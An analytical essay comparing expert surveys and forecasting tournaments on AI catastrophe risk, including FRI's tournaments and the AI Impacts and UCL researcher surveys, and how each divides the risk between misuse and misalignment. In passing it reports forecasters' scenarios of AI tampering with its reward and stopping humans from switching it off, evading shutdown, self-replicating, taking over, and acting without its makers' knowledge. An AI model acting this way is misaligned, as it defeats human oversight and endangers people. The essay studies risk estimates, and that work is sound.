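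A more basic gap is that the survey records hardly anything about respondents' reasons. *Compiling resources comparing AI misuse, misalignment, and incompetence risk and tractability* (2022) reports that neither the public write-up nor the private one explains why experts ranked misalignment and misuse as they did. Readers can criticise Ord's estimate step by step because he published the steps, but they can't do that with the survey's median of 10% for misuse.

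### Bensinger's two questions

Rob Bensinger ran a survey in May 2021, after arguing online against an analysis that gave a low probability to one class of AI risk. He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, or who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (about 38%) answered, and he published their answers as *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*.

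In both questions, he asked for the probability that humanity's future would turn out "drastically less" valuable overall than it might have been. The cause was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" in the first question and "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" in the second.

The second question covers only misalignment. It excludes catastrophes in which AI does what the people deploying it wanted, such as when a terrorist's AI system designs the pathogen he asked for or a dictator's AI system obeys him. The first question doesn't exclude such cases. Bensinger told respondents to compare our future with that of an otherwise similar world that put a huge effort into technical safety, such as 10,000 well-coordinated researchers working for 200 years. One respondent reasoned that such an effort might also prevent failures of coordination,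 possibly including nuclear war and entrenched authoritarianism, and so answered 10% to the first question and 5% to the second.

Overall, however, answers to the second question were higher, with a median of 30% and a mean of 40%, against a median of 20% and a mean of about 30% for the first. Respondents gave several reasons for thinking that research alone would not remove the risk of misalignment. The company building the AI might apply a solution badly or not at all. Safe systems might always be less capable than unsafe ones, so competition would favour the unsafe ones. One respondent, who answered 20% and 90%, thought that technical research was necessary but that the world also needed a far wider set of efforts.

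On the second question, the answers varied a great deal by employer:

| Group | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| No affiliation given | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone who named an organisation other than MIRI | 28% | 26% |
| All respondents | 40% | 30% |

Only five respondents said they worked at MIRI and none said they worked at DeepMind, though some of those who gave no affiliation may have worked at MIRI. In 2017 Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would put more than 10% on a claim much like his first question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers who answered from those organisations (58%) did so.

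The second question leaves out misuse, but respondents still read it in different ways. One answered 50% but said that a narrower reading, which ignored futures where advanced AI never arrives, would lower the figure to about 15%. Another noted that the people deploying an AI system may have bad intentions, so the world could be better off if it disobeyed them. Taking the question literally would have lowered that person's answer from 56% to 38%. "Drastically less" was also vague. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, while Ord requires the loss of most of it.

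### Why the two surveys disagree

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's respondents gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 23% to an AI catastrophe from any cause, including war and misuse. Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% and a mean of 40% to one from misalignment alone. A catastrophe from one cause cannot be more probable than a catastrophe from any cause, so the two groups either held different beliefs or answered differently because of how the surveys worked. In the first survey, the median share of the risk assigned to the three misaligned-AI scenarios was half. Half of the 10% median total is 5%, a sixth of Bensinger's median. Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, but no reasonable correction would close the gap.

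Some of the difference comes from who answered. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the earlier one, but removing those five lowers his mean only from 40% to about 35%. Other differences in the samples may matter more, since the earlier survey went to more organisations whose main concern was not advanced AI. Bensinger also acknowledged that some people might have given higher answers because they knew he rated the risk as high or had followed the argument that prompted the survey.

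The answer format may also have affected the answers. Bensinger let people write down any probability, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave them a list that began at 0.0001%. Fourteen of its 33 choices were below 10% and only two were above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list makes a low answer look normal. The organisers had used a list because people reason poorly about very small probabilities, which is a sensible precaution for respondents whose real estimate is one in ten thousand. But the list may have drawn people undecided between 5% and 40% towards its middle choice, 20%. The median answer was two choices below that.

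## Superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022–2025

Both of those surveys polled people who already worked on AI risk. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together experts of this kind and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and offered both groups money for persuading others. The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Her tables contain forecasts from 88 superforecasters, though, so the two figures are probably swapped.

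The experts came from several fields, including AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and were not a neutral sample. Readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* online cite figures from the full report on who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, and many people in that movement regard AI as a leading threat. The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. If worried experts were more likely to stay, the experts' medians overstate the concern in their fields, but the dropout rates alone can't show whether this happened.

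### How the tournament worked

Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and then refined them in teams. Each team wrote up the main arguments from its discussions, and FRI gave prizes for good written reasoning.

Accuracy was harder to reward because the outcomes of forecasts about 2100 won't be known for decades. For questions about years after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. The closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts, the higher the score. If the superforecasters' median for some risk was 0.4% and the experts' was 3%, a participant who had predicted 0.5% and 4% would score better than one who had predicted 5% for both, regardless of what either believed about the risk.

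People with high scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but it was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth, which was only five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts. Hadshar points out that this was because they predicted other superforecasters more accurately, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with one another, so their higher scores may come from knowing each other's views and may not support their lower risk estimates.

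### What the two groups forecast

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The superforecasters' median probabilities for 2100 were:

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
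| Causes other than human activity | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 1% |

AI experts were far more worried about AI than superforecasters were. Their median probabilities, from about 30 people, were 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction caused by AI. The experts' median probability of extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure. All the experts together put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 20% and of extinction at 6%. The gap between experts and superforecasters, in percentage points, was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war.

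The pathogen figures come from a survey that most participants answered after the main tournament. FRI left these questions out of the tournament because its funders worried about information hazards, the danger that such forecasts or discussion might help someone do harm. FRI asked the questions only once, and participants could not revise their answers in teams as they could for AI and nuclear war.

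The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but extinction from AI five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. The 2008 Oxford survey had shown the same pattern. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast gives a rough idea of how often the superforecasters expected each kind of catastrophe to kill nearly everyone, which was about 18% of the time for AI, 2% for nuclear war and 1% for engineered pathogens.

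Hadshar writes that the superforecasters agreed with Toby Ord about how the risks compare, though not about their size. The figures she cites don't fully support this. Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' estimate for AI is only five times their estimate for nuclear war. They also rank nuclear war and engineered pathogens in the opposite order. Ord thought engineered pandemics about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord's definition of catastrophe is broader than FRI's and his estimates run to 2120, but neither difference would reverse the order.

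The very small estimates need particular caution because they may depend on how the question was asked. In the discussion of FRI's announcement, a reader noted that estimates of extinction risk from members of the public were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that he expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could substantially change the ratio between 0.38% and 0.01%.

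### Which deaths count as caused by AI

FRI asked how likely it was that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The question doesn't mention anyone's aims, so a catastrophe caused by a system acting against its makers' wishes would count, and one caused by a system following their instructions could too.

An AI-assisted pandemic could therefore fall in two rows. If a terrorist released a pathogen designed with an AI system, the result could count as both an engineered pandemic and a catastrophe caused by AI. The team write-ups that Hadshar quotes suggest that some forecasters put such cases under AI. One team traced part of the risk to AI "used in areas with existing catastrophic risks (war, nuclear material, pathogens)". Another worried that armed forces would adopt AI for strategic planning without understanding it, and that the chance of a resulting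 nuclear war was growing. It is unclear whether these forecasters also counted such events under pathogens or nuclear war.

The tournament data therefore can't be split into misuse and misalignment, but they do show how each group compared the risk from AI with the risks from nuclear weapons and pathogens. Engineered pathogens account for 27% of the catastrophe risk that superforecasters assigned to pathogens and AI combined, and about 3% of the extinction risk. These shares don't measure misuse, because the pathogen row includes pandemics in which AI plays no part, and the AI row may include deaths from AI that did what someone asked.

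A strong assumption narrows the possible split a little further. If disasters in which people misuse AI are about as survivable as other engineered pandemics, roughly 1 in 80 would end in extinction. Even if the superforecasters' whole 2.13% for AI catastrophe were misuse, it would then produce only about 0.03 percentage points of extinction risk, and they forecast 0.38%. More than nine-tenths of their extinction risk from AI would have to come from something else, presumably AI systems acting on their own. The same assumption narrows the split much less for catastrophes. At least 17% of the risk would have to come from something other than misuse, and the remaining 83% could be either.

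The assumption may well be wrong, because AI-designed pathogens could be much deadlier than anything a laboratory could make without AI, which is partly why people worry about them. If they were about 14 times as likely as other engineered pathogens to kill nearly everyone, misuse could account for the superforecasters' entire 0.38%. The calculation also treats the ratio of two medians as if it were one person's belief.

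FRI's definitions also leave out permanent disempowerment. An AI takeover that large numbers of people survived would not count in the tournament, nor would a lasting dictatorship that used AI to keep power without mass killing. The tournament figures therefore exclude some outcomes that Ord included in his 1 in 10. FRI's 2025 and 2026 panels asked about more specific causes.

### The reasons the teams gave

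Most of the arguments in the teams' written rationales concern AI systems with aims of their own. Hadshar groups them by topic: whether advanced AI would arrive in time, how it could kill so many people, whether it would have any reason to, how suddenly it would emerge, whether it would be misaligned, and whether people would give it power. None of these topics covers how many people would want to use AI for mass killing. The equivalent question was central to Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics.

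Forecasters with higher estimates described several routes from misaligned aims to mass death. One team's AI expert argued that tampering with its own reward would usually be easier for an advanced system than earning it. People who noticed would want to modify the system or switch it off, so it could protect its reward only by stopping them. Other teams described deaths as a side effect. An AI told to prevent metal from corroding might lower atmospheric oxygen, or one running on vast numbers of servers might cool the planet because computers work better in the cold.

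Forecasters with lower estimates mostly doubted that an AI would go on to kill the last survivors. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to uncontacted tribes. The tribes alone have twice the population that FRI used as its threshold for extinction. Another team compared people in remote places to raccoons, arguing that a hostile AI would have no reason to hunt them down because they would pose no threat to it. These arguments help explain why the superforecasters gave extinction a much lower probability than catastrophe.

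Another argument for low estimates was that an AI interested in human affairs would probably want to control people, because it could use them as a resource. That would make extinction less likely but would hardly reduce the risk of takeover. A forecaster convinced by this argument could expect misaligned AI to rule the world by 2100 and still give a very low answer to both of FRI's questions.

Some of the arguments also apply to misuse. One team doubted that any actor, however intelligent, could design, build and release a biological weapon that would kill a tenth of humanity, because this would take a lot of laboratory work. Another expected AI to help defenders too, for instance by speeding up the development of antidotes and vaccines, though these would take time to produce.

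The teams also disagreed about nuclear weapons. Some forecasters expected armed forces to use AI to respond faster to a suspected attack, and thought it might launch by mistake. Others saw no reason to give AI any control over the weapons, because delays built into nuclear war make faster decisions useless. An accidental launch would involve no malicious user, and an AI that misreads a sensor isn't pursuing aims of its own, so the launch would be closer to what the DeepMind team calls a mistake.

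One team imagined a case that combines misuse and misalignment. A military programme trains a computer virus to take over industrial control systems and start a nuclear war against an enemy, and the virus passes its test. It then decides to prove itself in a real situation and, without its makers' knowledge, launches the attack on a day of military parades. The makers intended the virus to be capable of mass killing but didn't intend it to attack when it did. A forecaster who had to choose between misuse and misalignment could reasonably pick either.

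### Did the forecasts depend on when AGI arrives?

After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered gave a median of 1% for extinction by 2100, compared with their tournament median of 0.225% for extinction from AI. Hadshar concludes that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk from AI. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

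That may be mostly due to the wording. The tournament question was about extinction caused by AI, but the later one asked for "the probability of human extinction" without naming a cause. In the tournament, the two groups' medians for extinction from any cause were also 1% and 6%. Somewhat different people answered the two questions, so the match could be a coincidence. Still, assuming AGI by 2070 may have made little difference to the forecasts, and the later question may simply have covered nuclear war, pandemics and all other causes as well.

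### Sceptics and worried experts try to persuade each other, 2023

Four months of discussion in the tournament changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on questions about the distant future, where nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they report that participants who argued most strongly for AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The same people overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

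Another explanation was that the participants had not really engaged with one another. Some had complained about this, and one participant, Peter McCluskey, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. FRI therefore ran a smaller project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people who disagreed worked together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

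Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. FRI expected them to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%, and found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through a wider search. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, and in a survey at the end each group summarised the other's arguments well.

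FRI asked both sides for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It counted extinction, or a collapse that left either fewer than a million people or a world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The answers were:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
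| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to growing government and public interest in AI risk after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments. A fourth moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. That person's overall worry about misaligned AI may not have changed, because the project did not count a takeover as an existential catastrophe if it left many people alive and the economy running.

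The gap was smaller for mass death. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and the concerned group gave 32%. The sceptics evidently thought AI much more likely to kill most people than to end humanity, perhaps because survivors would be hard to reach or because society would recover. The two estimates still differed 32-fold, so the groups disagreed about much more than whether a few people would survive.

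### Which questions would have narrowed the gap?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 questions that would resolve by 2030 and might shift people's forecasts, and FRI collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average over the possible answers, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

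Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, said in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*) that the sceptics gave the finding only about a 1% chance, but that it would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to about 1%. A consistent forecaster who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

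The two sides mostly ranked different questions highest. The concerned group's top questions tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' tended to be about the development of lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. This is the closest the project came to a difference over misuse and misalignment, since people could use a new lethal technology without any misaligned AI. But the sceptics may have cared about such technologies because a hostile AI would need them.

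Whether major powers would go to war was another important question for the concerned group. Karger thought this might be because a war would speed up investment in AI and so raise several AI risks, including AI-assisted biological attacks. If he is right, the concerned participants saw human conflict as one route to catastrophe, even though their main worry was alignment. The Forecasting Research Institute notes in its summary that people within each group also disagreed about which AI dangers were most likely.

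### Wider harms over a thousand years

The two sides' estimates were much closer when FRI asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction. The sceptics' median probability that at least one of three bad outcomes would occur was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The outcomes were human extinction caused by AI intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse; misaligned AI reducing the human population by half or more; and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse.

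These totals combine misuse and misalignment, so the 30% and 40% don't show how the risk divides between them. As the report words it, the list includes a misaligned AI killing half of humanity, but not people using AI to kill as many in a war or pandemic, unless that also led to extinction or very low well-being. In the interview, Karger described the list more loosely, as covering a fall in population through either misuse or misalignment. If the participants read the report's wording strictly, their totals leave out one of the most obvious kinds of misuse.

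The sceptics' 30% is 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe by 2100. The broader set of harms and the much longer period both contribute to the difference, but we can't separate their effects from these medians alone. Timing clearly mattered. Both sides gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

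Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the two sides reasoned differently. The sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both starting points are mainly about AI acting on its own and have no obvious bearing on how often people would use AI to do harm.

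### Who was more accurate by 2025?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts from 2022. The questions covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, bioweapons and nuclear weapons.

Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had done so by more. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to the results that actually happened:

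| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

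The superforecasters' median date for the first AI gold medal at the Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, so both were years too late.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had also expected faster progress than the superforecasters on AI, which made their forecasts more accurate there.

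Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Members of the public did far worse. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. FRI attributes this partly to the number of questions about unlikely events, which did not happen, and about things that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that current trends would continue.

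FRI had hoped that accuracy on the 38 early questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

The experts' better record on AI may give some support to their higher estimates of AI risk, but less than it would if the two sides disagreed mainly about whether AI would become very capable this century. In the 2023 project, both sides already expected that it would. The record does count against the sceptics' belief that danger is centuries away, since progress came sooner than they expected. It does not help divide the risk between misuse and misalignment, because faster progress would bring both dangers closer.

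More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters thought this was 1% likely and the experts 9%.

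## Surveys of machine-learning researchers, 2022–2026

Only about 30 AI experts gave forecasts on AI in the tournament. Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts has put a similar question to thousands of people who publish machine-learning research. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of power. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reported a mean of 18.3% in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

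AI Impacts also asked some respondents a narrower question, about catastrophes caused by human inability to control advanced AI. In 2023 this question drew a higher median than the broader one, so subtracting one median from the other can't show how much risk researchers assign to misuse, war and other causes.

Opinion moved less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The median tends to jump from 5% to 10% once half the respondents answer 10% or more, because few people choose a number between those two values. In December 2024, 51% answered 10% or more, across all versions of the question combined.

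### Who answered

AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading venues. In 2022 the venues were the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

| | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Respondents | 738 | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | about 17% | 15% | 10% |
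| Median chance of extinction or similar from AI | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people | 2059 | 2047 | 2042 |

For the latest survey, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts warns that the sample probably has too few researchers from the companies building the most advanced AI, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. The results therefore reflect opinion in the wider research field better than opinion inside those companies.

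AI Impacts gives each respondent a random selection of the questions so that it can cover more topics without making the survey longer. This has caused some confusion about how many people answered the question on extinction. In 2023 only about a quarter of respondents gave a probability of extinction within 100 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the others had received a different version of the question, and 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions.

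### A narrower question with a higher answer

All three versions concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

| Version | Cause | Deadline | Answers in 2023 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% |
| Control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | about 660 | 10% |
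| Hundred-year | "future AI advances" | Next 100 years | about 660 | 5% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the count for the broad version and a mean answer of 16.2%. The other two counts are estimates based on the 95% of the sample who answered some version. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models the broad question, and their median answer was 10%, the same as the researchers' in December 2024.

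The broad version of the question covers every catastrophe that results from AI advances, including the misuse of obedient AI. The control version covers only those that result from people failing to control advanced AI, so a consistent respondent cannot give it a higher probability. If one person answered 10% to the control version and 5% to the broad one, the implied chance of an AI catastrophe from causes other than loss of control would be minus 5%.

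Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the difference between the medians doesn't show that anyone answered inconsistently. Chance could have put more worried people in the group asked about losing control of AI, and a small imbalance could move the median a long way. In 2023, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance ranged from 38% to 51% across the survey's questions on outcomes as bad as extinction. The highest share must belong to the control version, since its median was 10%, which means at least half the group gave 10% or more. The gap between the control and broad versions was therefore at most 13 percentage points, which is less dramatic than one median being double the other.

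With groups of this size, chance alone would typically produce a gap of two or three points. The medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

A more likely cause is that the control version describes a specific, familiar story. People often judge an event more likely when the description includes a plausible cause, even though added detail cannot raise its probability. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. "Future AI advances" might bring to mind better translation or medical imaging, and respondents then have to think of a way these could end humanity. The phrase "inability to control" gives them one. The fault-tree study suggests that respondents who had to think of causes themselves would miss some.

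Respondents may also read the control version as conditional, assuming that "future advanced AI systems" will exist and estimating only the chance that people fail to control them. The broad version makes this reading less likely. One researcher in Bensinger's 2021 survey described almost the same ambiguity.

The 2024 results may have the same problem. The mean was 18.2% across all three versions and 18.3% for the broad version. If about half the respondents got the broad version, as in 2023, the other two versions must together have averaged about 18.1%. Both should have been lower, because each covers only part of what the broad version covers.

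These figures could mean that researchers attribute nearly all the risk to loss of control, since someone who believed that would give almost the same answer to the broad and control versions. The figures fit equally well if many respondents have a rough number in mind for "unlikely but serious" and give it whatever the exact cause. AI Impacts could distinguish these explanations by giving both versions to the same people. Respondents would probably notice that one version includes the other, and the difference between their answers would be a usable estimate of the risk from everything except loss of control.

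AI Impacts says it cannot tell how much of the probability respondents gave was for literal extinction and how much was for disempowerment. Some respondents' comments described outcomes other than extinction. AI Impacts adds that "extinction" may tend to bring different causes to mind than "disempowerment" does. This could greatly affect the split between misuse and misalignment, because a lasting dictatorship is a natural example of disempowerment but not of extinction.

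### Concern about eleven scenarios

The survey's other evidence on causes points towards people. AI Impacts listed eleven ways in which AI might do harm over the next thirty years and asked how much concern each deserved. One, as TIME (2024) quoted it, was that "authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population". In 2023 at least a third of respondents thought that every scenario deserved substantial or extreme concern, AI Impacts reported. Portfolio gives these shares for December 2024:

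| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern | Who directs the harm |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 83% | Mostly people |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 77% | People or AI systems |
| Dangerous groups gain powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 69–72% | People |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their population | 69–72% | People |
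| AI makes economic inequality worse | 69–72% | Nobody in particular |
| Powerful AI has the wrong goals | 46% | AI systems |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 43% | AI systems |

About 70% of researchers were seriously concerned about dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers using AI, and about 45% about AI systems that go wrong by themselves. Ord's table has the reverse order, with unaligned AI as the largest risk, but the two measure different things. Respondents could express extreme concern about all eleven scenarios, so the percentages don't show how they would divide the total risk between misuse and misalignment. Concern also reflects how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Deepfakes are already common, so a researcher can be extremely concerned about them without thinking that they could end humanity.

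A group that obtains an engineered virus might kill a hundred people or a billion, and a respondent who expected the smaller attack could still choose "substantial". The scenario about AI with the wrong goals is much closer to an existential catastrophe. If the question had asked only about the loss of humanity's future, some of the 70% would presumably not have reported this much concern, though no published figure shows how many. The 2008 Oxford survey gives a reason to expect this, because it ranked AI much higher as a cause of extinction than of smaller disasters.

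More researchers think that human misuse of AI deserves serious attention within thirty years than think the same of machines turning against people. This counts against the view that researchers who worry about AI worry mostly about the machines. The ratings measure priorities, so a forecaster who puts 80% of existential risk on misalignment could agree with them.

### What researchers name when nobody gives them a list

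*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey by researchers at University College London of people who had posted papers in four AI-related categories of a preprint server. The survey ran in June and July 2024, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. It asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" without offering a list of answers. One researcher drafted categories of worry from a tenth of the answers, and the team then sorted all 3,718 answers, placing some in two or three categories.

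| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use (intentional harm by criminals or members of the public) | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

No single worry dominates the responses. The paper's "malicious use" is what other researchers usually mean by misuse, while its "misuse" includes people who use AI badly without wanting to hurt anyone. The boundary is unclear in practice. The paper's example of "misuse" is a respondent who feared a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malice.

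An exact comparison is impossible because it is unclear how many of the "misuse" answers were about bad intent and how many answers fell into both categories. Depending on those numbers, between 10.6% and 20.5% of respondents named deliberate harm, while between 4% and 7% named alignment, control or existential risk. Respondents therefore named deliberate harm at least one and a half times as often, and perhaps five times as often. Counting misinformation or the concentration of power with deliberate harm would widen the gap.

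An open question avoids partition dependence, but researchers still have to decide how to group the answers. If they split harm caused by people into malicious use, misinformation and concentration of power, each category looks smaller than a single combined category would.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure for existential risk as a correction to AI safety researchers' focus on long-term and speculative dangers. They conclude that most AI researchers see AI as "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people deploy it. One respondent feared what people do with "stupid" AI, not a rogue superintelligence.

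Their question did not measure how likely researchers think an existential catastrophe is, though. A researcher who gives it a 10% chance can still worry most about unemployment, which seems much more likely and closer. Portfolio similarly argues that the 3% does not refute the AI Impacts figures. Researchers who are optimistic about AI can also give high estimates. In the London survey, 87% of respondents thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

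The London team's method is well suited to finding out what researchers want governments to deal with first. Bengio and colleagues' report on AI safety and Ord's book are about what could end humanity's prospects. The open answers give little evidence on that question, except that researchers rarely think of such threats first.

Longer conversations with researchers closer to advanced AI raised different concerns. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 AI researchers about systems that could take over AI development. Twenty called this automation one of the most severe and urgent risks. The researchers most often raised concerns about concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities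 for internal use.

In the London survey, only 3.9% named concentration of power as their main worry. The difference from the interviews may come mostly from the topic, because secret, fast-improving AI at a few companies naturally raises the question of who would control it. It may also reflect who took part, since 25 people cannot represent a field. The interviews add a way in which self-improving AI, usually classed as a misalignment danger, also makes a takeover by humans more likely. An interviewee who fears a company with a private lead in AI could be thinking of the company's leaders, of AI systems they fail to control, or of both.

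### Criticism of the AI Impacts surveys

O'Donovan and colleagues argue that AI Impacts undermines its results by asking researchers for probabilities as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and by giving them the outcome to consider, so they cannot describe the risk in their own terms. They also note that the organisation focuses on existential risk.

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace replies that the numbers are rough and people should not rely on their exact values, but that they are still evidence. Thousands of answers disprove the common claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and governments have to act on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. These are fair defences of the headline figure, but they don't help with the split between misuse and misalignment, where the exact wording of the cause changed the median.

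Wording also affects answers to questions that are not about extinction. In the December 2024 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they did not give a 50% chance to the full automation of every occupation until 2098. AI Impacts discloses such differences and deliberately asks about the same topic in several ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists these framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

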